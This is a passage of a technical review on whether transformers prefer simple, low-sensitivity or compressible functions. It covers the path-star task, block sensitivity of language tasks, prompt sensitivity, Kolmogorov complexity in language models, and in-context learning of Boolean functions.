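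C-RASP correctly predicts the difficulty of eight of the nine tasks, two more than sensitivity does. But its predictions about named positions are right partly by luck. It predicts that the AND and the parity of named positions are hard because lookups are hard, yet the transformers learned single lookups at every size. Real attention can pick out a position by its content, which C-RASP's counting cannot do. The transformers must therefore have difficulty learning to combine the lookups.

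C-RASP is also used in theories of length generalisation. Zhou and colleagues (2024) conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short program in a related language solves the task at every length. Huang and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this: if a suitable C-RASP program exists, an idealised learner that always chooses the simplest transformer fitting all inputs up to some length eventually generalises. Actual training is less reliable. A short C-RASP program can match brackets of one type at any depth, but only one of the 27 designs that Altabaa and colleagues trained on this task generalised to size 256, and it did so with only one of its five seeds.

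Abbe and colleagues (2024) propose a measure called globality, which is roughly the number of input tokens relevant to the answer and depends on the distribution of inputs. They conjecture that transformers can learn to do better than guessing if and only if globality stays constant as inputs grow. Unlike the circuit classes, this conjecture addresses learning directly. On the rough description of globality above, though, the parity of two named positions involves only four tokens (two bits and two names) at any input length, so globality doesn't obviously explain why the transformers failed to learn it.

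### A graph task that is hard for another reason

The path-star task also has a simple rule that is hard to learn, though it doesn't use bit strings. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced the task, and Frydenlund (2025) studies it in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. Each graph has several arms leading out from one start node. The network reads the edges in random order, along with the start node and the node at the end of one arm, and must write out that arm.

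Suppose a network must find the path from 5 to 3 in a graph with the edges 2→6, 5→8, 8→3 and 5→2. The answer is 5, 8, 3. The only choice is whether to go from 5 to 8 or to 2, and the network has to work backwards from 3 to make it. Transformers that read from left to right do no better than choosing a branch at random. Frydenlund confirmed this for eight-layer transformers trained on 100 million examples, on graphs of only nine nodes.

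Teacher forcing, the usual way of training language models, helps cause the failure because it supplies the correct earlier nodes. Given 8, the network can find 3 by looking up a single edge. It quickly learns this shortcut, which works for every node except the one after the start. Each graph therefore provides only one useful training signal for learning the whole backward search.

Another possible explanation for the difficulty of the path-star task is its sensitivity. Hu and colleagues (2025) showed that parity can be written as a path-star task. In a graph with two arms, swapping everything after a certain point moves the target to the other arm and changes the correct first step, so each possible swap acts like one bit of a parity. But a nine-node graph with two arms has only three places for such a swap, and transformers have no trouble with the parity of three bits. Frydenlund reports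 little empirical support for the sensitivity explanation.

Changes to training are better evidence, because they leave the function and its sensitivity unchanged. When Frydenlund hid some of the earlier nodes during training, or replaced them with random ones, transformers learned the task on small graphs. If node 8 is hidden, for example, the network can no longer reach node 3 by following one edge from the previous node. On longer arms, it has to perform parts of the backward search during training that it needs for the first choice. The method still worked less well as the arms became longer or more numerous.

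Extra training signals help when they teach a step that the answer needs. Altabaa and colleagues found that transformers trained only on the final answer could not learn to detect whether a given edge appeared in a list. When the researchers put the question before the list and added a label after each edge showing whether it was the one in question, transformers passed at every size except 128, where the best run scored 87 per cent.

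## Sensitivity of natural language tasks

Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that a bias towards low sensitivity may help transformers in practice, because tasks such as judging film reviews are much less sensitive than parity. Checking this requires a measure of sensitivity for text, and flipping one input at a time, as with bits, doesn't work well for words. Unlike a bit, a word has thousands of alternatives, and most of them turn the sentence into nonsense. A classifier's label for "a gorgeous, Tuesday, seductive movie" hardly matters, since nobody writes such reviews. Words also depend on one another, so a reviewer who disliked the film would have changed all the adjectives, not just one. And texts vary in length, so there is no fixed set of n-word inputs to average over.

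### Resampling groups of words

Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, let a language model choose the changes. For a text x and a function f that gives every text a label between −1 and 1, the measure works as follows:

1. Pick a group P of word positions and keep all the other words.
2. Let the language model fill the gaps several times with words that fit the context.
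3. Label each new text and compute the variance of the labels.
4. Repeat this for other groups, then divide the text into non-overlapping groups whose variances have the largest possible sum.

In symbols:

s(f, x, P) = Var( f(X) ), where X agrees with x outside P

bs(f, x) = max Σᵢ s(f, x, Pᵢ), over all divisions of x into disjoint groups P₁, P₂, …

The result, bs(f, x), is the block sensitivity of f at x, and its average over typical texts is the block sensitivity of the task. Each variance is at most 1. If the inputs are random bits and every group is a single bit, the sum equals the ordinary sensitivity, because a bit that affects the label gives −1 and 1 equally often, with a variance of 1.

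Two invented reviews illustrate the measure. If every label is 1 or −1 and a share p of the new texts is positive, the variance is 4p(1 − p). Suppose that in the first review, one remaining positive adjective is enough to keep all the new texts positive.

| Review | Words resampled | Positive labels | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny, generous film | One or two adjectives | 100% | 0 |
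| A warm, funny, generous film | All three adjectives | 50% | 1 |
| The film is not good | "not" | 50% | 1 |
| The film is not good | "good" | 20% | 0.64 |

The first review has a block sensitivity of 1 because only a group with all three adjectives can change its label, and groups cannot overlap. The second review has a block sensitivity of 1.64. Changing either the negation or the adjective can reverse its label ("very good", "not bad"), so negation works like the parity of two bits here.

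Real reviews show a similar pattern. When Hahn and colleagues resampled "gorgeous" in "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", all ten replacements left the review positive. The review's block sensitivity is 0.93. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", the replacements for "funny" included "bleak" and "honest", and the variance in sentiment was 0.58. This review has three groups of words whose replacement can reverse its label, and its block sensitivity is 1.88.

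Tasks that compare two texts have more places where a change can alter the answer. In RTE, a dataset of such pairs, the task is to decide whether the first text implies the second. In one pair, the first text reports that Apple executives attacked Steve Jobs and that he later resigned, and the second is "Steve Jobs worked for Apple". Hahn and colleagues found five separate groups of words in this pair that could each be changed to break the implication. For example, the first text could be about Chris Cook, or the second could say "Google" instead of "Apple".

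### Measuring real tasks

Hahn and colleagues used XLNet, a language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text, to draw ten replacements for each group. They could not ask people to label all the new texts, so for most tasks they used RoBERTa fine-tuned on the task. They did this for at least 150 texts per task.

An 11-word text has 2,048 possible groups, so they tried only runs of up to eight adjacent tokens and combinations of larger chunks, at most 216 groups for a text of that length. On 20 short reviews, this shortcut lowered the average block sensitivity from 1.59 to 1.35 but hardly affected which reviews scored highest (the correlation was 0.95). Sampling error pushes the estimate up, because ten samples give a noisy variance and choosing the division with the largest sum favours groups whose variance came out too high by chance.

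| Task | Block sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Classifying reviews and opinions | Low, mostly below 3 |
| Identifying a word's class or grammatical relation | Low |
| Choosing between "himself" and "themselves" | Slightly higher |
| Locating the word that another word depends on | Higher |
| Rating how similar two sentences are (STS-B) | Low |
| Recognising duplicate questions (QQP) | Low |
| Recognising paraphrases (MRPC) | Among the highest |
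| Recognising implications (RTE) | Among the highest |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | Among the highest |

(Hahn and colleagues count 15 tasks, although they describe 18.) MRPC and QQP are nearly the same task, but their scores differ widely, so block sensitivity depends on the dataset as well as the task. A flaw in the dataset can also lower the score. For example, if the first sentence of a pair reveals the answer, changing the second will rarely reverse it.

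High scores on RTE could also have come from RoBERTa making mistakes on unusual texts. To check this, Hahn and colleagues had people label the new versions of 60 film reviews and 30 RTE pairs. In 11 to 18 per cent of responses, people said the text made no sense. Block sensitivity computed from the human labels had a correlation with the original estimates of 0.85 for reviews and 0.91 for RTE. The human scores for RTE were lower than RoBERTa's but still clearly higher than those for reviews.

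In a second check, 30 people rewrote texts to find as many separate changes as possible that would reverse the label. They found more in RTE pairs than in reviews, even though they could alter only the first text of each pair. This is evidence that the tasks differ, and it does not rely on any model.

### Sensitivity and errors

Hahn and colleagues expected simple classifiers to do badly on sensitive tasks, partly because of a bound. Consider a model that computes a vector of length at most C from each window of k neighbouring words, averages these vectors, and applies a final function whose slope is at most L. Its block sensitivity is at most 2L²C²k² for texts of any length:

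1. Changing a group of m words affects at most km of the roughly n vectors in the average.
2. The average therefore moves by at most 2Ckm/n, which limits the variance of the output to 2L²C²k²m²/n².
3. The group sizes add up to n, so their squares add up to at most n².

A bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, has k = 1. The bound still allows high sensitivity if the final function is steep enough, so experiments are needed to determine whether such models fail on sensitive tasks.

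The experiments compared a bag-of-words model, an LSTM that reads in both directions, and RoBERTa. Only RoBERTa was pretrained as a whole, although the bag-of-words model used pretrained word vectors. The table shows the correlation across tasks between block sensitivity and each model's improvement over always giving the most common answer. The two columns differ in the language model used to choose the replacements.

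| Model | Replacements by XLNet | Replacements by u-PMLM |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | −0.71 | −0.66 |
| LSTM | −0.82 | −0.76 |
| RoBERTa | −0.05 | −0.07 |

The simple models did worse on more sensitive tasks, but RoBERTa did not. RoBERTa's result is partly a consequence of the method, because a model that cannot do a task also gives a poor estimate of the task's sensitivity. When Hahn and colleagues used the LSTM to label RTE pairs, on which it was no more accurate than chance, every pair had a block sensitivity of about 0.5. They therefore needed tasks that RoBERTa did well, so its performance could not vary much with sensitivity.

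Within a single task, sensitivity did predict RoBERTa's errors. Among 445 film reviews, all three models were less accurate on the more sensitive ones, and the estimated effect was no smaller for RoBERTa (−1.37) than for the bag-of-words model (−1.22) or the LSTM (−1.16). RoBERTa was still the most accurate on sensitive reviews, which tended to mix positive and negative phrases. Sensitivity was not significantly related to review length.

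The models in this comparison are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. It is also unclear whether block sensitivity predicts difficulty better than measures that take less computation. Cook, Lalor and Abbasi (2025), in *No Simple Answer to Data Complexity*, compared seven ways to score how hard a text is to classify, not including block sensitivity, and found that recording the training loss gives rankings similar to those of methods that take more computation.

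### Large language models and their prompts

*How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (Lu, Schuff and Gurevych, 2023) applied the same resampling to GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2 and other models of the time. It measured sensitivity as the share of predictions that differ from the most common one, rather than as a variance. If a model gives the same answer to 8 of 11 versions of a text, its sensitivity is 3/11, or 0.27. Across models and prompts, sensitivity had a correlation of −0.88 with accuracy.

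Part of this correlation comes from the experimental design. Some of the prompts contained the correct answer, and a model that copies it will be accurate and insensitive to changes in the rest of the text. Random sampling of answers also contributed, since the correlation weakened to −0.55 when the models always gave their most likely answer. Lu and colleagues infer that the models gave several answers similar probabilities on sensitive texts, so the measure partly reflects uncertainty. Higher sensitivity doesn't always mean lower accuracy. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised average sensitivity from 0.23 to 0.27 and accuracy from 71 to 73 per cent.

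Most later work on "prompt sensitivity" measures something else, namely how much a model's performance changes when the wording changes but the meaning does not. A perfect model would have no sensitivity of this kind, even on RTE. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* and *Brittlebench* find that it persists:

- In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), replacing words with synonyms cost Mistral Large 9.4 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while changing the sentence structure cost it 2.0.
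- *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and spacing changes lower accuracy by several points even in the largest models tested. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as models with openly available weights.

However, some reports exaggerate prompt sensitivity. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and attributed much of the reported sensitivity to rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer as wrong if its wording is unexpected. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang et al., 2026) compared 50 open models and found that prompt sensitivity was lower in larger models, after fine-tuning, and when the prompt included examples. These results don't show whether language tasks themselves have low sensitivity, because the correct answer stays the same when the prompt changes.

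Hiding words gives a closer match to Boolean sensitivity. Each word in a text of n words can be shown or hidden, which gives 2ⁿ versions, and a model's output on them can be written as a sum of parities, as in the Fourier formula. *SPEX* (2025) reports that for deep networks, a few small sets of words account for most of the weight in this sum. The output's average sensitivity to hiding a word is therefore far below the maximum.

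*ProxySPEX* (2025) adds that when several words together have a strong effect on a language model's output, smaller sets of the same words usually do too. Parity is the opposite case, because knowing only some of the input bits is useless for predicting the output. If language itself has this structure, a learner can improve gradually, which may matter as much as low sensitivity. But these results describe trained models, which may have failed to learn the parts of language that resemble parity. The experiments also hide words from the input, and many of the resulting texts are unlike any natural text.

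### Does the bias explain why transformers suit language?

The argument that it does requires four claims to be true:

1. Language tasks have low sensitivity.
2. Transformers prefer low-sensitivity functions more strongly than rival architectures do, on text as well as on bit strings.
3. This preference makes them generalise better on language tasks.
4. The benefit is large compared with the other advantages of transformers.

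Language tasks have low sensitivity compared with parity or random labels. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that film reviews with random labels would have a normalised sensitivity near ½, and that models take much longer to fit them. But almost any task with some structure looks simple next to random labels. In Hahn and colleagues' data, block sensitivity levels off for review classification as texts get longer, but keeps rising for the GLUE benchmark, which includes RTE and MRPC. That difference matters because Hahn and Rofin's theorem penalises functions whose sensitivity grows in proportion to length.

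The scores also depend on the model that chooses the replacements. A model that always put back the original words would give every task a sensitivity of 0, and one with more varied suggestions would give higher scores. XLNet and u-PMLM produced similar scores across tasks, with a correlation of 0.87, so comparisons between tasks are more reliable than claims that a particular score is low.

The evidence that transformers end up less sensitive than LSTMs on text is mixed, with no such gap on film reviews. LSTMs also have a low-sensitivity bias. Hahn and colleagues found that random Boolean functions of 7 bits have a block sensitivity of about 4.5, while LSTMs with random weights consistently had a lower one. When they trained LSTMs on randomly chosen functions, the networks learned the less sensitive ones quickly but did little better than chance on highly sensitive ones, even after 100,000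 steps. If low sensitivity makes language easy to learn, it should help LSTMs as well.

It is even less certain whether the bias improves generalisation on language. RoBERTa's lead over the LSTM grew with the sensitivity of the task, the opposite of what we would expect if its main strength were a preference for insensitive functions. Hahn and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model sensitive operations that are useful for many tasks, so the model then only has to learn a simple, insensitive classifier. On this view, pretrained transformers succeed because they have partly overcome the bias. The comparison can't show whether the bias helps, because RoBERTa had far more pretraining as well as a different architecture.

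Hahn and Rofin say that a low-sensitivity bias does not necessarily help on real data. Their theory suggests that transformers generalise well only to the extent that the data have bounded sensitivity. The theory also covers only functions with a single output, whereas language models learn by predicting every token in a text.

The success of transformers also has good explanations that are unrelated to sensitivity. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that transformers are efficient to train and handle long-distance dependencies well. Parallel processing lets a transformer learn from more text than an LSTM in the same time, and attention gives each word direct access to distant ones.

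A fairer test would be to pretrain transformers and recurrent networks of similar size on the same text, then compare them on tasks that vary separately in block sensitivity and in the distance between relevant words. If the low-sensitivity bias is the main reason for the transformers' success, their lead should be greatest on low-sensitivity tasks, whatever the distance. If long-range access matters more, their lead should grow with distance. Training on the same amount of text would remove the benefit of faster training, so if the lead disappeared, that would suggest it had come from parallel training.

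## Whether pretrained language models prefer compressible sequences

Sensitivity is defined by comparing a function's outputs on many inputs, so it doesn't apply to a single sequence such as 0101010101. But a sequence has a description length, and a language model assigns it a probability, so researchers can ask whether language models give higher probabilities to sequences with shorter descriptions.

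### Description length and its stand-ins

The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program in a fixed programming language that outputs x. The instruction "print 01 five times" produces 0101010101, while an irregular string such as 0110001011 probably has no shorter description than the string itself. The difference is small for ten symbols but large for a million. The regular string still needs only a short program with a larger count, while a typical irregular string of that length needs about a million bits. Nearly all strings are irregular in this sense, since at most 1 in 512 strings of any given length has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself.

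A preference for compressible strings would not particularly bias a network against parity. Listing the outputs of a four-bit function for the inputs 0000 to 1111 gives 0101010101010101 for copying the last bit and 0110100110010110 for parity. Very short programs can produce either string, although parity is far more sensitive to changes in its input.

No program can compute K(x) for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That short program would then describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Any program that outputs x gives an upper limit on K(x), but there is no general way to show that no shorter program exists.

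Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so researchers use substitutes. One is the size of a compressed file plus the size of the program that unpacks it, which gives an upper limit on the complexity. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after shuffling it, so much of the saving came from the order of the text. Another approach uses a programming language so small that a computer can list all its short programs. A third measure, Levin's Kt, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, which makes the measure computable, as Hernández-Orallo (2026) explains in *Artificiality's First Exam*.

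### From probabilities to code lengths

A language model can also compress sequences. If it gives the next symbol a probability of p, arithmetic coding can store that symbol in about −log₂ p bits, and the number of bits for the whole sequence is the sum over its symbols. A symbol with a probability of ½ takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten.

*The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng et al., 2025) illustrates this with a sequence of 74 numbers between 0 and 255. The sequence contains some patternless numbers, three runs that increase in steps of 3, 1 and 5 respectively, and a repeat of an earlier piece. A language model gave the first number a probability of 0.00028, which takes 11.8 bits to encode, and the last number, which is in the repeated piece, a probability of 0.97, which takes 0.04 bits.

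| Way of storing the sequence | Bits |
|---|---|
| Eight bits per number | 592 |
| gzip, a common file compressor | More than 592 |
| Language model with arithmetic coding | 416 |
| Short program | 320 |

Gzip exploits repeated strings and frequent symbols, so it can't use the constant step in a sequence such as 110, 113, 116. The language model's compression figure excludes the model itself, which takes up gigabytes and is needed for decoding.

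A model's probabilities define a code in which more probable sequences are shorter, so every model favours sequences that are compressible in its own code. A test for simplicity bias therefore needs a measure of complexity that does not come from the model.

### GPT-3 and integer sequences

Goldblum and colleagues listed all the formulas, up to a small size, that combine the number 2 and the position i (counted from 0) by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for one of these formulas that produces it. They wrote out the sequences with commas between the numbers, stopped each one after 30 digits, and added up the log-probabilities that GPT-3 models assigned to the digits.

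The probability the models gave a sequence fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. This pattern resembles the Solomonoff prior, a theoretical distribution in which each program of ℓ bits contributes 2^(−ℓ) to the probability of its output. Davinci, the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than the much smaller Ada did. The larger models' predictions also became confident after fewer digits.

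Part of this pattern may have other causes. Thirty digits cover 20 terms of the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3 but only 10 of the fourth powers, so a model has fewer terms from which to infer the rule of a fast-growing sequence. A model may also recognise a rule but be unable to calculate the next term. Larger models are better at arithmetic, which would raise their probabilities even if they had no stronger preference for simple rules.

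GPT-3 dates from 2020, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment on current models. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports a similar effect of size in Chronos, a family of models that forecast numerical data. Larger Chronos models more consistently chose the simpler of two continuations.

### A test on newer models

The closest recent test is Ozelim and Zenil's (2026) *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*. They listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a language with five instructions. They then calculated the exact probability of each next symbol in a program's output, giving more weight to shorter and faster programs. Language models up to GPT-5.6 received the output one symbol at a time and assigned probabilities to a 0, a 1 or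 the end of the output.

On average, the models' predictions were further from the exact probabilities than equal odds for zero, one and end of string. The average divergence was between 0.29 and 0.50 bits, depending on the position in the string, compared with 0.19 bits for equal odds. Most of the gap came from predicting the end, where the way Ozelim and Zenil selected their tasks distorts the comparison. But on the zeros and ones alone, 69 of 80 runs did worse than equal odds. Larger models came no closer to the exact probabilities.

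This does not contradict the GPT-3 result, because the two tests measure complexity in different languages. Switching languages changes K(x) by at most a constant, but for strings of up to eight bits that constant can affect K(x) more than the string does. The prompt also did not identify the language that had produced the output. The models' predictions evidently do not follow this language's ranking of short strings, but the models may still favour patterns that are simple to state in English or Python. Ozelim and Zenil found that the models' predictions were about as accurate as those of simple methods that count the symbols seen so far.

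### The frequency objection

People write 1, 2, 3 and 2, 4, 6 far more often than sequences with long formulas. A model that learns to predict text must give common sequences high probabilities, whether or not it has its own bias toward simplicity. The GPT-3 results could therefore reflect the frequency of simple sequences in the training text. The effect of model size fits this explanation, since a larger model can learn those frequencies more accurately.

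An untrained model has seen no text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested GPT-2 models with random weights. They used strings of two tokens and measured complexity by the shortest block that produces the string when repeated. This gives 0000000000 a complexity of 1 and 0101010101 a complexity of 2. Among strings of ten tokens, the untrained models produced the simple ones more often than chance. For strings of 100 tokens, Goldblum and colleagues compared average complexity before and after training, with 100,000 strings from each source:

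| Source of strings | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |
| Fair coin | 98.36 | – |

The untrained models differ from the coin by far more than sampling error, but the difference is only about 1 per cent of that between trained GPT-2 Base and the coin, and even less for the larger models.

The measure also makes the untrained result hard to interpret. A string's complexity is 100 minus the length of the longest piece, short of the whole string, that appears at both its start and its end. That piece averages 1.64 tokens for the coin's strings and about 2 for the untrained models'. A model that slightly favoured one token over the other would produce such a difference even if it ignored token order.

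Teney and colleagues' results on random transformers, and the work on Boolean functions in random networks, show that some simplicity bias exists before training. But this bias cannot account for most of trained GPT-2's preference for compressible sequences unless training greatly amplifies it, and comparing models before and after training cannot show such amplification.

An experiment that holds frequency constant would answer the objection better. *The Density of Thought* (2026) reports such an experiment with models of 2 to 50 million parameters. Even when simple and complex sentences were equally common in the training data, the models gave complex ones too much probability. This is the opposite of a simplicity bias, but the paper measures complexity by the depth of a sentence's grammatical structure. A deeply nested sentence can still be easy to compress, so the result doesn't settle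 whether models prefer sequences with short descriptions.

Another approach uses sequences unlikely to be common in any training text. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) generated sequences from random finite-state machines and asked models, including GPT-5, to complete them. An exhaustive search for a matching machine could solve nearly all the tasks, yet simple rules based on the last few symbols tended to beat the language models. The models evidently benefited little from the fact that these unfamiliar sequences had short descriptions.

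Models with public training data would allow a more direct test. Researchers could count how often each integer sequence occurs in the data, then check whether the model still favours the simpler of two equally common sequences.

### Training on the output of random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained transformers, LSTMs and other recurrent networks to predict the output of randomly generated programs. They chose this data so that sequences with short descriptions would be common. If each instruction is chosen at random, a given short program is more likely to appear than a given long one. The probability of an output is the total probability of all the programs that produce it, as in the Solomonoff prior. A network that learned these probabilities perfectly would make the same predictions as that prior, up to the limits on program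 length and running time.

The programs used a language with seven instructions, ran for at most 1,000 steps and produced up to 256 symbols. Grau-Moya and colleagues could not calculate the ideal predictions, so they compared the networks with a code based on a shortened version of the program behind each sequence. All the networks did better than this code, although they were not given the programs. The comparison is loose because the code counts only one program for each sequence, and several may produce the same output.

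Larger networks predicted better, and all networks did worse on the output of longer programs. The transformers also became slightly more accurate on a separate set of algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, but they failed on sequences longer than those in training.

Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that large language models may generalise from a prompt by roughly performing Solomonoff induction, or prediction with the Solomonoff prior. But they trained their networks on data designed to make simple sequences common. Their experiment shows that networks can acquire a preference for short programs from the frequencies in their training data, which is the mechanism proposed in the frequency objection.

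Even a network close to the ideal on average can do badly on complex sequences. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose average loss is η bits above the ideal. On a source with prior probability w, the predictor's extra error can be of order η/w. Suppose η is 0.01 and the source has a 20-bit description, so that w is about one in a million. Ignoring constant factors, the ideal predictor's total error is at most 20, while the approximate predictor's could reach about 10,000. Such sources are rare enough that the average error over all sources stays small.

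### Finding a short description

A model may predict a regular sequence well without being able to state its rule. Yoran and colleagues tested whether models can state the rule by asking them to write the shortest Python program that outputs a given sequence. Some sequences were 128-byte pieces of text, audio or DNA. Others came from random programs that count, repeat, reverse and interleave lists.

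The table shows the share of programs that produced the right sequence and the average size of the correct programs, as a multiple of the sequence's gzip-compressed size. SeqCoder-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that Yoran and colleagues trained on a million synthetic sequences paired with their programs.

| Model | Text: correct | Text: size | Synthetic: correct | Synthetic: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
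| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 3.12 | 8.5% | 2.48 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6.5% | 3.17 | 33.3% | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2% | 1.94 | 44.7% | 1.65 |
| SeqCoder-8B | 0.0% | – | 92.5% | 0.56 |

GPT-4o did better on text than on synthetic sequences because it could succeed by copying. In a sample of correct programs by GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, more than 95 per cent of the programs for natural data just repeated the input. Only 20 per cent did so for synthetic sequences, so the models did use some of the patterns. Their programs were still larger than the gzip files, partly because gzip compresses Python code poorly. Yoran and colleagues measured SeqCoder's programs with an encoding designed for the small language it writes in, which gave SeqCoder an advantage.

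SeqCoder learned to find short programs for the kind of sequence it was trained on but failed almost completely on natural data, so its results do not show a general ability to find short descriptions. The other models date from 2024, and their scores are probably out of date because newer models write much better code.

In the more recent *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues gave frontier models sequences of increasing complexity. According to Hernández-Orallo, the models mostly copied here too, answering requests for a pattern with the equivalent of "print the sequence". He objects that most of these sequences were binary and that some had more than one reasonable continuation.

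Hernández-Orallo's own test measures a sequence's complexity by the length of its description in ordinary language, calculated from the probabilities of a 14-billion-parameter model, plus the logarithm of the running time. Twelve language models did worse on more complex sequences (correlation −0.79). By this measure, "the kings and queens of England" is a short description of a long list because the model has already learned the list. The measure includes familiarity by design, so the correlation cannot show whether models do better on simpler sequences when all the sequences are equally familiar.

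## Choosing simple hypotheses from examples in the prompt

Suppose a prompt gives three labelled strings, 01101 → 0, 10010 → 1 and 11000 → 1, and asks for the label of 11100. One rule that fits all three examples is to copy the first bit, which gives 1. Another is to output 1 only when zeros outnumber ones, which gives 0. Language models can infer rules from examples like these without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning, so we can test whether they follow the simpler rule when several fit.

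### Training a network to learn from prompts

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, introduced the set-up that most of this research uses:

1. Choose a class of functions, such as linear functions, and draw one function f from it at random.
2. Draw random inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and compute their labels.
3. Write the prompt as x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), and so on.
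4. Train a transformer to predict each label from everything before it.
5. Draw a new function and new inputs for the next prompt.

The function changes with every prompt, so the transformer has to learn a method for working it out from the examples instead of storing it in its weights.

In the main experiment, each input was a list of 20 numbers and the label was a weighted sum of them. Twenty examples are enough to determine the 20 weights exactly. The transformer's average squared error, divided by 20, was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Its training included 32 million sets of weights, but even the closest of these would have given an error of about 0.2, so memorising them can't explain the result.

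With fewer than 20 examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data. The transformer's predictions matched those of the set with the smallest overall magnitude, which is the best guess when the weights come from the Gaussian distribution used in training. Garg and colleagues also trained a transformer on functions with only 3 non-zero weights out of 20. It needed fewer examples than least squares, the standard way to fit a linear function, and did about as well as Lasso, a method designed for sparse functions. Both transformers had the same architecture, so the functions used in training determined which kind of solution each one produced.

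### Which Boolean functions transformers learn in context

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023) applied this set-up to bit strings in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, a later paper than the one on sparse functions. The table shows accuracy on the last string in the prompt. "Nearest neighbour" gives each string the label of the most similar earlier one. "Feedforward" is a new network trained by gradient descent on the examples from a single prompt.

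| Class of functions | Bits | Strings in prompt | Nearest neighbour | Feedforward | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 28 | 70 | 81.3% | 94.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| OR of three conjunctions | 28 | 100 | 80.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 95.2% |
| Majority of a hidden set of bits | 28 | 100 | 67.8% | 84.0% | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| Threshold functions | 28 | 70 | 77.1% | 89.6% | 83.9% | 85.3% |
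| Parity of 2 hidden bits | 10 | 140 | 81.7% | 100.0% | 51.1% | 53.7% |
| Parity of 3 hidden bits | 20 | 140 | 55.3% | 50.2% | 50.0% | 49.1% |
| Parity of any hidden set of bits | 20 | 140 | 49.2% | 50.6% | 49.6% | 50.6% |

A conjunction requires certain bits to have certain values, such as "bit 2 is 1 and bit 6 is 0". A threshold function gives each bit a weight of −1, 0 or 1 and checks whether the total exceeds some number. (Always giving the same label is right about 70 per cent of the time for conjunctions and about half the time for threshold functions and parities.)

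The number of possible functions doesn't explain these results. Transformers identified the right conjunction of 28 bits from about 23 trillion possibilities. But on parities of 2 bits out of 10, they did little better than guessing even with 139 labels, though there are only 45 such parities and six labels could in principle be enough to identify the right one.

Average sensitivity doesn't explain these results either. The parity of two bits has an average sensitivity of 2, slightly lower than that of a typical majority function in this experiment, which depends on about eight bits. Transformers can also learn the parity of a few fixed bits in their weights, but here they had to learn a general method for finding out which bits matter.

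For parities of any set of bits, that method involves computing another parity. Suppose the prompt contains 1100 → 1 and 0110 → 0, and the query is 1010. The query has a 1 exactly where the two examples differ, so its label must be the parity of their labels, which is 1. With 20-bit strings, the answer typically depends on about ten of the labels in the prompt, and changing any one of them changes the answer.

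The failure on two hidden bits is harder to explain. A network could test all 45 pairs in parallel, or compare the query with earlier strings, as nearest neighbour does to reach 82 per cent. Transformers can learn nearest neighbour, since one reached 100 per cent when Bhattamishra and colleagues labelled strings by that rule. But on parity, the gradients fell almost to zero soon after training began, so the transformer never improved enough to find such a method. Bhattamishra and colleagues leave the reason open.

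The best predictor of difficulty they found was the average correlation between two functions drawn from the same class, which is about 0.95 for conjunctions, 0.21 for majority and close to zero for parity. When this correlation is high, a network can improve early in training by learning what the functions have in common. But the correlation is also almost zero for threshold functions, on which transformers reached 85 per cent accuracy. Threshold functions give the network another way to improve gradually, because each relevant bit is correlated with the labels within a prompt, which is not true of parity.

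Attention isn't necessary for in-context learning. LSTMs came within two points of transformers on every class in the table except the parity of two bits, where both were close to chance. Hyena, which uses long convolutions instead of attention, also matched transformers on the Boolean classes but reached only 85.5 per cent on the nearest-neighbour task. RetNet and DSS, two other alternatives to standard attention, did worse on threshold functions, at about 73 and 72 per cent.

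### Examples chosen by a teacher

A teaching sequence is a set of examples that only one function in the class fits. Take the conjunction "bit 1 and bit 3 are both 1", on four bits:

| String | Label | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 1 | Bits 1 and 3 can't be required to be 0, and bits 2 and 4 can't be required to be 1 |
| 1111 | 1 | Bits 2 and 4 can't be required to be 0 either, so they don't matter |
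| 0010 | 0 | Bit 1 has to be 1 |
| 1000 | 0 | Bit 3 has to be 1 |

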